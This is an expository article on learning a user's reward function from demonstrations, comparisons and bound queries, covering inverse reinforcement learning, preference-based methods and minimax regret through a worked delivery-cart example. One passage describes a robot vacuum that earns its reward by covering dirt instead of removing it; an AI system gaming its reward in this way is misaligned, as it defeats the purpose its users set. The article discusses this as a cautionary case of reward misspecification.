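# Learning a user's reward function from demonstrations, comparisons and bound queries

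## Why rewards have to be learned, and what there is to learn from

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system works out what a person wants from evidence the person provides. The person may demonstrate the task, choose between two ways of doing it, or answer yes-or-no questions about what an outcome is worth. The system uses this evidence to narrow down a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and then looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. This person is the user, though many papers use the term "expert", "tutor" or "annotator" instead.

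Reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn to act by trial and error, usually starts from a reward function that a designer has already written. This is easy for a board game, where the reward can be based on winning, but in other tasks someone has to decide what to reward and by how much. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard simulated walking robot for which researchers combined bonuses for survival and forward movement with a penalty for effort, choosing the weights by hand. In many real applications nobody has such a formula, and a good deal of current research tries to learn one from human feedback.

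### From rewards to the value of a policy

Most of this work models the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states and a set of actions. When the system takes action a in state s, it moves to state t with probability P(t | s, a), regardless of earlier states and actions. The reward function r assigns a number r(s, a) to each state-action pair. A discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less, and α(s) is the probability of starting in state s. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state.

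Running a policy produces a sequence of states and actions, a trajectory, and the trajectory's discounted return is

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The value of the policy is the average of this sum over everything that chance might do. There is a second way to write the same value, and nearly all the mathematics of reward learning rests on it. Count how often the policy takes each action in each state, giving a visit at step t the weight γᵗ:

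f(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

These are the policy's visitation frequencies. If γ is 0.9 and a policy is certain to take action a in state s at the first step and again at the third, and never otherwise, then f(s, a) = 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. So they are discounted counts and not probabilities, and in a process that never ends they add up to 1/(1 − γ). Now take the expected return, Σₜ γᵗ Σ Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a) r(s, a), and sum over the steps before summing over the pairs. The result is

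value = Σ r(s, a) f(s, a) = r·f

which is the dot product of two lists of numbers. The user's preferences fix r. The policy and the environment fix f.

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, build their method on this product and search over frequency vectors instead of policies. They lose nothing by it, since dividing f(s, a) by the total frequency of state s gives back the probability with which the policy takes a there. Not every vector is achievable, of course. The discounted visits to a state must equal its chance of being the starting state plus γ times the discounted flow into it from elsewhere:

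Σₐ f(t, a) = α(t) + γ Σ P(t | s, a) f(s, a)

These conditions are also linear in f, so when the reward is known, finding the best policy is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

Linearity also helps when the reward is unknown. Policy f is at least as good as policy g exactly when r·(f − g) ≥ 0. With f and g fixed, this is one linear inequality in the unknown numbers r. Each possible reward function is a point in a space with one dimension per state-action pair, and learning that the user prefers f to g rules out the points on one side of a flat boundary. A state-action pair that both policies visit equally often doesn't affect which policy is better, whatever its reward.

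All this assumes that what the user cares about adds up step by step, which may not be true. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) gives the example of someone collecting gold coins in a maze with traps, whose utility is the logarithm of the number of coins collected if they get out, and zero if they don't. No fixed reward per coin reproduces this utility, because the tenth coin adds less than the second. A designer can sometimes fix this by including the running count in the state, but this creates many more states.

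### Why users cannot just write the numbers down

Regan and Boutilier point out that people usually know which outcomes they like but find it extremely hard to say by how much, a problem decision analysts met long before anyone built learning systems. They add that the amounts matter because a policy trades one reward off against another. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driver, who balances several aims at once without being able to say how much each should count against the others. Some trade-offs do not even have a sensible number. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, mention work on cancer treatment in which the system should avoid a patient's death whatever else it has to sacrifice. An infinite penalty breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer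 has to pick an arbitrary finite number. This is risky because small changes in a reward function can produce very different behaviour.

A reward function can also be large, because it needs an entry for every state-action pair. One of Regan and Boutilier's test problems has only two computer servers sharing three units of resource under changing demand, but its 90 states and 10 actions require 900 entries. Structure helps, since the reward there breaks up into a utility for each server and a cost for moving resources, but someone still has to specify those utilities and that cost.

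The third difficulty is that r(s, a) should hold only the immediate reward, while people tend to judge a state by where it leads. Suppose a corridor has no reward of its own but leads, one step later, to a delivery that is worth 10 and ends the job. With γ = 0.9, the corridor's long-run value is 9. A user who reports 9 as its reward has counted the delivery twice. A robot that can wait in the corridor would then collect 9 at every step, for a total of 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90, against 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 for finishing the job, so it would never deliver anything. Regan and Boutilier admit that their method does not address this confusion.

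A designer who manages to fill in every entry can still reward the wrong behavior. Wirth and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt, so it can earn the reward by covering the dirt instead of removing it.

Learning rewards is still feasible because a system rarely needs the whole reward function. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based optimization and utility elicitation using the minimax decision criterion*, observe that preferences over impossible outcomes are irrelevant, and that precise values are unnecessary for options that another option already beats. A very partial description of the reward function is often enough to find the best decision, or one close to it. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, had already concluded that deciding what to ask is itself a decision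 problem, which weighs the user's time and effort against the quality of the final decision.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and bound queries

A demonstration is the user doing the task. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting from the behaviour and looking for reward functions that would make it optimal, or nearly so. In the notation above, if the user's behaviour is optimal and has frequencies f, then r·f ≥ r·g for every achievable g, so a single demonstration gives one inequality for each alternative. But the system has to guess what the alternatives were, because the user never chooses from an explicit list. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, call the set of options "implicit" and warn that a system which gets the set wrong may draw worse conclusions about the reward. For example, if the user did not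 know about a shortcut, not taking it is no evidence that they dislike it.

Comparisons require less of the user than demonstrations do. The user looks at two trajectories and says which is better, so they have to recognise good behaviour but need not be able to produce it. This matters in fields such as swarm robotics, where an expert can hardly design a reward or demonstrate the target behaviour but can often still rank what the robots do (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012, *APRIL*). Learning from such judgements is called preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL). Some PbRL methods recover a reward function, while others adjust the policy directly until it agrees with the user's choices. For the former, each answer supplies one inequality, so a comparison usually gives less information than a demonstration, though with a comparison both the system and the user know what the options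 were.

In a bound query, the system asks the user whether the reward r(s, a) is at least b. A yes raises the lower bound on that reward to b, and a no lowers the upper bound to b. This is the most targeted of the three kinds of evidence, since the system picks both the reward to ask about and the threshold. People are bad at numerical assessment, and answering a bound query seems to be a milder form of it. Decision analysts avoid numerical assessment with the standard gamble, in which a person chooses between getting an outcome for certain and a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. If the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, preferring the certain outcome to a lottery with a 60% chance of the best means that the outcome is worth at least 0.6. So a bound query can also be posed as a comparison in which one option is a lottery.

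### What the system knows at any moment

There are two common ways to record what the evidence has established. One is the feasible reward set, ℛ, which contains all reward functions consistent with what the user has shown or said so far. Regan and Boutilier allow its boundaries to come from limits the user gave at the outset, answers to queries, or observed behaviour. When every piece of evidence is a linear inequality, ℛ has flat sides.

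For example, a delivery cart picks one of three routes, and the trip then ends. Route A is worth x to the user, route B is worth y, and route C is worth exactly 3. The system's only information about x and y is that x lies between 2 and 10 and y lies between 0 and 6. This is an MDP with one decision state, three actions and a single step, so discounting has no effect. The reward vector is r = (x, y, 3). Routes A, B and C have visitation frequencies (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so their dot products with r are x, y and 3, which match the routes' values.

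Since the system already knows what C is worth, the feasible reward set is a rectangle in the (x, y) plane, 8 units wide and 6 high, with an area of 48. The best route depends on which point in the rectangle is the true one. Near (10, 0) the user would want A, near (2, 6) the user would want B, and near (2, 0) the user would prefer C to both. The cart must either choose a route without knowing the true point or ask a question first.

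Evidence shrinks the rectangle, and the kind of evidence determines the shape that remains. A bound query on x cuts it with a vertical line and a bound query on y with a horizontal one, so the remainder is always a smaller rectangle. Wang and Boutilier rely on this property in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, because separate bounds on each number keep the calculations simple. A comparison between A and B cuts along the slanted line x = y. The limits on x then depend on y, and Boutilier and colleagues need different, more complex methods to handle the result.

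The other way to record knowledge is a probability distribution over reward functions. Unlike a set, a distribution can show that some possible rewards are more likely than others. The system starts with a prior, which is the distribution before any evidence, and updates it by Bayes' rule each time the user does or says something. In the cart example, a uniform prior would spread probability evenly over the rectangle, while a dispatcher who knew that most users dislike route B would put more of the probability at low values of y.

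Boutilier and colleagues defend using a set of possible rewards on practical grounds. Good priors over something as complicated as a person's utility function are hard to construct for a wide class of users, and calculating with them requires approximations. Bounds are easier to obtain. They also support guarantees, because a limit on the loss that holds for every reward in the set also holds on average under any distribution over that set. Bayesians reply that a system that knows some rewards are improbable wastes that knowledge by treating all rewards alike, and ends up too cautious.

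User error may be the stronger argument for a Bayesian approach. Boutilier and colleagues assume that users answer correctly, and their procedures never ask a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one, so mistakes go undetected. One wrong answer excludes the true reward from the set of possible rewards, and no later answer can restore it.

### Allowing for imperfect choices

To learn from people who make mistakes, a system needs a model of how the mistakes arise. The usual one is the noisy-choice model, which many papers call Boltzmann-rational or soft-max choice. Let C be the set of options and r(c) the total reward of the behaviour that option c stands for. The user picks c with probability

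P(c | r) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where the sum runs over all options c′ in C. The number β sets how reliable the user is. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the best option takes nearly all the probability. With two options the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

P(1 over 2) = exp(β r₁) / (exp(β r₁) + exp(β r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so the user makes more errors when the rewards are closer together. Suppose route A is really worth 5, and the user chooses between A and C. The user picks A about 88% of the time at β = 1, about 55% at β = 0.1, and more than 99% at β = 3.

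Bayes' rule lets us use this formula to learn a reward function, because the new probability of a reward function is proportional to its old probability times P(c | r). If the user picks A over C and β is 1, the probability of x = 5 is multiplied by 0.88 before rescaling, and the probability of x = 2 by 0.27. This makes x = 2 less likely relative to x = 5 but doesn't rule it out. Treating the same answer as a hard fact would imply that x ≥ 3 and rule out x = 2. Jeon and colleagues show that this hard reading is the limit of the noisy one as β goes to infinity, where the only rewards left are those under which the user's choice was the best available. The feasible set and the probability distribution are therefore more closely related than the disagreement over priors suggests.

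The same formula covers all three kinds of evidence. For a comparison, C contains the two trajectories being compared. For a demonstration, C contains every trajectory the user could have produced. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis instead apply the idea to each step, so the probability of an action in a state grows exponentially with the long-run value of taking it and acting optimally afterwards. A bound query in its standard-gamble form also fits, because Jeon and colleagues allow an option to be a distribution over trajectories, scored by its expected reward, and a lottery is such a distribution. They do not list bound queries among their own examples.

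Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that people settle for options that are good enough. They fix how far below the best option the user's choices fall on average and assume nothing else about those choices, which technically means taking the distribution with maximum entropy. The result is the exponential form, with a larger average shortfall giving a smaller β. This is a reason to use the model when one knows little about the user, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

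### Three separate beginnings

The three approaches grew up apart, which explains why they have three vocabularies for much the same problem.

Bound queries come from decision analysis, whose practitioners interviewed people facing hard choices and used standard gambles to measure their utilities. By the 1990s and early 2000s, researchers were automating these interviews. Some methods kept linear constraints on the utility function and refined them until a single action was provably best, while others put a probability distribution over utilities. In 2003, Wang and Boutilier kept the constraints but let the system make a recommendation before any option was provably best. The system chose by minimax regret, a criterion for limiting worst-case loss that the statistician Leonard Savage had introduced but not fully endorsed. Boutilier and colleagues extended the approach to products with many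 attributes, such as rental cars, and in 2009 Regan and Boutilier extended it to MDPs, where an action can affect what happens much later.

Inverse reinforcement learning began with a three-page abstract by Stuart Russell, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). According to LessWrong's entry on the subject, one of his motives was scientific, since the reward functions of humans and animals aren't visible but might be reconstructed from behaviour. Another was to have machines learn a task from a demonstrator. Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They also characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, which is a feasible reward set, though they didn't call it that. Because the set was inconveniently large, they used a rule of thumb to pick one member, whereas a decision analyst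 would have asked another question to narrow it.

Preference-based methods arrived about a decade later, with two papers at the same European machine learning conference in 2011. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), a robot repeatedly demonstrated a candidate policy, an expert ranked it against earlier ones, and the robot used the rankings to estimate which new policies were worth trying. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng and colleagues, 2011) started from an existing reinforcement learning method and replaced its classifier with one that learns to rank. The motivation for this work was that numerical rewards are often missing or, in the words of *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012), "defined arbitrarily" to suit the algorithms. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train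 neural networks as reward functions, and the approach later became a standard part of training language models.

These lines of research overlap. Regan and Boutilier noted that IRL could supply constraints for their feasible set, and Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis restated the whole of IRL as a problem of preference elicitation. But some shared terms have different meanings, and "regret" is the most confusing. The regret of a policy f under a reward r is the difference in value between the best policy for that reward and f, or max r·g − r·f over all achievable g. Max regret is the largest regret a policy could have under any reward in the feasible set. Minimax regret is the smallest max regret that any policy achieves, and the name also covers the rule of choosing that policy. Cumulative regret is the total value a learner loses while learning, so it measures the speed of learning. The regret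 preference model is a theory that people compare behaviours by how far each falls short of the best available, not a rule for making decisions. Some economists have also built the emotion of regret into theories of choice. Boutilier and colleagues expressly set that emotion aside, and the regret they minimise comes from the system's uncertainty about the user.

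## Inferring rewards from demonstrations

Suppose the system watches the user make one delivery, and the user takes route A. If the user knows all three routes and always picks the best, then x ≥ y and x ≥ 3. These inequalities remove 10.5 of the 48 units of area in the rectangle of possible rewards, leaving 37.5. Route A is best at every remaining point, so the cart should take it. The rewards remain very uncertain, since x can be anything from 3 to 10 and y can still be anything from 0 to 6.

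If nothing ever changes, the cart can copy the user without learning a reward function. But if roadworks close route A, the cart has to choose between B and C, and the demonstration is almost no help because y may lie on either side of 3. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while a reward function carries over. This is true only if the system has found the right reward function, and IRL methods differ mostly in how they handle the many rewards that fit the demonstrations.

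### The inequalities behind an optimal policy

In a longer task each action has delayed consequences, so the inequalities take more work to find. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* handles the case where the system knows the user's whole policy. Let the reward depend only on the state, and write it as a list R with one entry per state. Relabel the actions so that a₁ is whatever the user does in each state. P₁ is the table of transition probabilities under a₁, and Pₐ is the table under some other action a. The long-run values V of following the user's policy satisfy V = R + γP₁V, which gives

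V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R

where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal when no switch to another action would improve on it. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from here. The reward for being in a state is the same whichever action the user takes, so it drops out, and only the value of the next state matters: P₁V ≥ PₐV. Substituting for V gives

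(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a

There is one inequality for each pair of a state and an alternative action, and all of them are linear in R. A problem with 90 states and 10 actions has 10⁹⁰ deterministic policies to compare with the user's, but only 810 of these inequalities.

Unfortunately, R = 0 satisfies all of these constraints. Under any constant reward, all policies are equally good, so the user's policy is optimal. More data of the same kind would not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward stays ambiguous even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

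Ng and Russell therefore added a preference among the solutions. They looked for the reward that best separates the user's policy from the alternatives. One version, which Cevher, in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, takes the margin in each state between the user's action and the second-best action, and adds up the margins. Doubling a reward function doubles its margins, so the sum has no maximum until someone limits the size of the rewards. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the two usual additions, a cap R_max on each reward and a penalty λ that favours rewards with many zeros:

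maximise Σₛ minₐ [(P₁(s) − Pₐ(s))(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|, with |R(s)| ≤ R_max

Here P₁(s) is the row of P₁ for state s, and the minimum runs over the actions other than a₁. Adding a few variables turns the minimum and the absolute values into linear constraints, so standard software can solve the problem as a linear programme.

The same rule applied to the cart would maximise x − max(y, 3) − λ(x + y). The answer is x = 10 and y = 0 when λ is just below 1, but x = 3 and y = 0 when λ is just above 1. The value inferred for route A from a single trip therefore depends on λ, which has nothing to do with the user. The linear programme is designed only to return a reward that would explain the behaviour, so it would be a mistake to read the numbers as measurements of how much the user values the route.

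Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis raise two more practical objections. The method needs a good estimate of the user's policy in every state, but a competent user may never visit some states. And in some problems every action has an equally good alternative, so there is no margin to maximise. Ng and Russell gave a version for the realistic case where the system sees only a finite set of trajectories, but Brown University's slides describe the original algorithm as an important first step that is not very practical.

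### Matching the user without finding the reward

Four years later, Abbeel and Ng found a way to do without the true reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). The designer has to supply the features φ(s), and only the user knows the weights w. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. For a driver, the features might record which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something.

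A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The value of the policy is then w·μ(π). This is the product r·f with the visits grouped by feature. If every state-action pair has its own feature, μ is the list of visitation frequencies.

Now suppose the system finds a policy π whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the user's, μ_E. Then

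|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because w has length at most 1. The bound holds for every permitted w, including the user's, so the system can earn nearly as much reward as the user without identifying the user's w.

To find such a policy, the algorithm keeps a list of candidates, starting with a random one. In each round it finds the weights under which the user outperforms every policy on the list by the widest margin. It then runs ordinary reinforcement learning with those weights and adds the resulting policy to the list. It stops when the widest margin falls to ε or less. Whatever the true weights are, some policy on the list then comes within ε of the user. Which policy this is may depend on the weights, so either a person picks one from the list, or the system chooses one at random before each run, with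 probabilities that bring the average feature expectations within ε of μ_E.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds depends on the number of features and not on the number of states. The same goes for the number of demonstrations. To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

trajectories from the user. This is a very cautious figure. With 15 features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and an error of 1 on a scale where values can reach 10, it comes to about 19,000 trajectories.

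The experiments needed far fewer demonstrations. In one, an optimal policy stood in for the user on a 128 by 128 grid, divided into 64 blocks of which about a tenth carried a reward. Moves failed 30% of the time. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a handful of trajectories. A rival that copied the expert's action in states it had seen and acted at random elsewhere needed many more. In a driving simulator, one author demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including a "nasty" style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies reproduced all five. The weights mostly made sense too. A collision got −0.077 for the careful driver, +0.234 for the nasty one and close to zero for a driver who stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. But there was no true reward to check against, and a person chose each final policy by looking at what the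 algorithm had produced, so the driving result is best read as showing that the method can pick up a style.

Matching also limits how much the system can improve on the user. A bound that limits the system to doing at most ε worse than the user also limits it to doing at most ε better. If a user takes route C by accident on one trip in ten, the cart will also take it on one trip in ten. To do better than the user, a system has to distinguish what the user wanted from what the user did, which requires a model of mistakes.

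### Bayesian methods and better-than-user performance

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from 2007, replaced the search for one reward function with a probability distribution over all of them. In the form that Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis give, the update is

P(r | demonstration) ∝ P(r) · exp(β Σₜ Q(sₜ, aₜ))

where Q(s, a) is the long-run value, under reward r, of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Rewards under which the user's actions look valuable gain probability.

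Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call the exponential term an ad hoc choice and probably the method's weakest point. The cart example shows how taking the formula literally can go wrong. After a trip along route A, Q is x, so large values of x become more probable and the distribution over y doesn't change. But the user passed over route B, which is surely some evidence that B is not worth 6.

Their own version is the step-by-step noisy-choice model, with Q(s, a) as the value of each action, so it compares the chosen action with the others available. For the cart with β = 1, a user takes route A with probability 0.705 if the true rewards are x = 6 and y = 5, and with probability 0.245 if they are x = 4 and y = 5. One trip along A therefore multiplies the odds of (6, 5) over (4, 5) by about 2.9. Five such trips multiply the odds by about 200 if the user's errors are independent.

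Restating IRL as preference elicitation means treating the rewards as unknown utilities and the actions as choices that reveal them imperfectly, then using Bayes' rule to infer the utilities from the choices. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also treat the user's reliability β as unknown and give it its own prior. The posterior over rewards and β has no closed form, so they sample from it. The sampler proposes a reward function and a value of β, solves the MDP for that reward, and computes how probable the user's actions would have been. It then accepts or rejects the proposal with a probability that depends on how the proposal compares with the current sample. In their experiments, they ran 10,000 steps and discarded the first 2,000.

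The system can now earn more reward than the user. The user with x = 6, y = 5 and β = 1 takes A on 70.5% of trips, B on 26% and C on 3.5%, earning 5.63 per trip on average. A system that infers from these trips that A is the best route, and always takes it, earns 6 per trip.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested the idea on randomly generated MDPs and mazes, averaging results over 100 runs. Their basic sampler produced policies that consistently outperformed the demonstrator, even when the demonstrator was already close to optimal. On average, neither Ng and Russell's linear programme nor Ramachandran and Amir's method, which Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis implemented themselves, improved on the demonstrator, and both were often much worse. Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic method stayed close to the demonstrator's performance but never exceeded it.

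The comparison favours the new method because the simulated demonstrators made exactly the kind of error that the sampler assumed, and real people may not. So the experiment shows that a system can surpass its teacher when it has the right model of the teacher's mistakes. The effect of a wrong model is a separate problem, best discussed with the evidence on how people actually choose.

In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, the same two researchers, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), call the exponential form awkward and hard to justify. They propose a prior on how far the user's policy falls short of the best one. If the shortfall is less than ε, the true reward must lie in the set of rewards under which the user's policy falls short by less than ε. Spreading probability over that set and averaging over plausible values of ε gives a distribution over rewards without a formula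 for individual choices. They also extend the method to several users, who may have different goals or different ways of pursuing the same one.

### Maximum entropy and the Pittsburgh taxis

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, came to the noisy-choice model from the other direction, through feature matching. When a user makes mistakes, many different mixtures of behaviour have the same feature totals as the user's, and Abbeel and Ng had no principled way to choose among them. Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution over paths that matches the totals and is otherwise as spread out as possible, which means the one with maximum entropy. When actions have certain outcomes, this gives a path ζ the probability

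P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z

where f_ζ lists the path's feature totals, θ holds the reward weights and Z is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all paths. It is the noisy-choice model again, with whole paths as the options and β absorbed into the size of θ.

The system learns the θ that makes the user's paths most probable. It follows the gradient, which is the user's average feature totals minus the totals that the current θ predicts. If the user drives more motorway miles than predicted, the weight on motorways goes up. The two sets of totals are equal at the best θ, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies here. With deterministic transitions the problem is also convex, so any local optimum is a global one.

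The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the predicted totals without listing every path. They work backwards from the possible end states to find how much of Z comes from the paths that follow each action, and convert these amounts into action probabilities. They then work forwards from the start to calculate the expected number of visits to each state.

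In the cart example, a noisy user reveals more than a perfect one. Suppose that over ten trips the user takes A seven times, B twice and C once, and that β = 1. The model matches these proportions when x − 3 = log 7 and y − 3 = log 2, so x is about 4.9 and y about 3.7. The occasional trips along B and C show how close their rewards are to A's. These estimates are rough because ten trips is a small sample, and they depend on knowing β.

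The exponential rule gives different probabilities when applied to whole paths than when applied at each step. Suppose three equally good paths lead from one place to another, and two of them share their first road. A driver who chooses afresh at each junction takes the shared road half the time, so the two paths that share it get 25% each and the third gets 50%. Under maximum entropy, which applies the rule to whole paths, each gets a third. Ziebart and colleagues object that the step-by-step model makes a path less probable for having many branches near it, so the best path may not be the most probable. They attribute that model to Ramachandran and Amir, among others.

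They compared the two on GPS records that they collected over 12 weeks from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They modeled the road network as a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 road segments as states. They discarded trips that were too short, circular or noisy, then trained on 20% of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and numbers of left and right turns, and learned one set of weights for all the drivers. Each model predicted the route of a test trip from its start and destination.

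| Model | Share of route distance predicted | Trips with at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Choice at each junction, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Choice at each junction, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

Maximum margin planning, an earlier method, looks for costs that make the demonstrated route clearly better than any other. The differences between maximum entropy and each of the other models are statistically significant, but some are small. Assuming that taxi drivers take the fastest route gets 72% of the distance right without any learning, and maximum entropy improves on the best junction-by-junction result by about one percentage point. The models differ more in the probabilities they assign. The average log probability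 of the test routes was −6.85 under maximum entropy and −7.91 under the junction model, so a typical route was nearly three times as probable under maximum entropy (taking these as natural logarithms). That matters for a system that has to predict a driver's destination from the first part of a trip, another task that Ziebart and colleagues tried. Both tests show that the weights predict routes well, but neither shows that the weights are what the drivers really cared about.

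### Neural networks

Adding up Z is feasible on a road map, but not for a robot whose states are camera images or the continuous positions of its joints. A feature list is also hard to write for such a robot. Adversarial methods deal with both problems by training two neural networks against each other. As Yu and colleagues describe the construction, one network is a policy that generates trajectories, producing trajectory τ with probability q(τ). The other holds a reward function R and uses it to estimate the probability that a trajectory came from the user:

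D(τ) = (exp(R(τ))/Z) / (exp(R(τ))/Z + q(τ))

Training raises R on the user's trajectories and lowers it on the generated ones. Meanwhile, the policy learns to collect as much R as it can while keeping its behaviour varied. If training converges, q(τ) is proportional to exp(R(τ)), which is the maximum entropy model, and D is one half everywhere because the two sources are indistinguishable. The system can estimate Z from samples, so it doesn't have to list the paths.

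Using whole trajectories makes this training erratic, so adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares single state-action pairs. Its network recovers the advantage of each action, which is how the action's long-run value compares with that of the best action in the same state. Deriving a reward function that would work in a new environment takes a further step. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), by Ho and Ermon (2016), is a closely related method that aims to learn the policy. A policy is enough if the goal is only to imitate, but it doesn't help on its own when route A closes.

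### How many demonstrations are enough

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this question much better than earlier theory did. They study the objective behind both GAIL and later maximum entropy methods. For each candidate reward, the system computes how much better the best policy could do than the user, with a bonus for varied behaviour. It then picks the reward with the smallest gap.

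In earlier guarantees for IRL, the error shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a rate of 1/n, so cutting the guaranteed error to a tenth takes ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trajectory distributions of the user and the learned policy, beyond the divergence that even the best reward in the class would leave. When actions have deterministic outcomes and the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the error is of order d/n. They also prove that no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate in that setting, apart from logarithmic factors.

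The paper assumes features for which no two sets of weights lead to the same behaviour, which rules out the ambiguity that troubled Ng and Russell. When transitions are random, nobody yet knows whether any method can both run fast and use as little data as theory allows. The paper has no experiments.

Behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the user's actions by supervised learning, achieves the same d/n rate as IRL when d features describe the policy well. For pure imitation, the choice between them therefore depends on whether the user's goals or actions are simpler to describe. A driver's goals may depend on only a few features even though the driving itself is complicated, in which case IRL should need fewer demonstrations.

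### Learning from several imperfect users

IRL is in wide use in autonomous driving and robotics, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025). In these fields, as with language models, the demonstrations often come from many people of uneven skill, and perhaps none of them performs the task optimally. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, return to the feasible reward set to deal with this. For each demonstrator k the designer declares a limit εₖ on how far that person falls short. The feasible set then contains the rewards r that satisfy

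max r·g − r·fₖ ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k

The left-hand side is the regret of demonstrator k, whose visitation frequencies are fₖ. The frequencies and the rewards are each scaled to sum to 1, which fixes the units of εₖ.

In the cart example, two imperfect demonstrators who disagree can reveal far more about the rewards than one perfect demonstrator. Suppose two dispatchers want the same thing, and each is known to choose routes within 1 of the best. The first takes A, which leaves 43.5 of the 48 units of area, more than the 37.5 left by a perfect user, and B may still be the best route. The second takes B. Now y must be at least 2, and x and y can differ by at most 1, which leaves a thin band with an area of 7.5. The system still can't tell whether A or B is better, but either route is within 1 of the best.

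Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set, and they give conditions under which the set converges to the rewards for which the unseen optimal policy is optimal. Under one set of conditions, no demonstrator needs to be close to optimal, as long as together they cover enough of the task. Maximum entropy methods can fail here because they tend to give high reward to whatever people do often, including mistakes that most people make.

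Kim and colleagues simulated demonstrators on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew one shortcut and ignored the other 19. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward, where zero is a perfect score. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, the shortfall under their method dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. Under maximum entropy it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550, because nearly all the demonstrators ignored any given shortcut.

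Kim and colleagues then tried a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems that require a chain of calls to five tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool and made dummy calls in place of the others. They tested whether the learned scores ranked a correct answer above one with at most one wrong call. With all five demonstrators, the feasible-set method did so 75% of the time. Maximum entropy averaged 32% across the different numbers of demonstrators, which is worse than guessing. The model is small and the task is artificial, and they tested only the scores, without using them to train a better model. The result is evidence that the method can work with a neural network, but it doesn't show how well the method would work with real human writers.

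The weak point is εₖ, because someone has to know how bad each demonstrator is. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. Tightening too far can permanently exclude the true reward. If the designer had declared both dispatchers perfect, their two trips would have left only the line x = y between 3 and 6, which excludes a true reward of x = 4 and y = 5.

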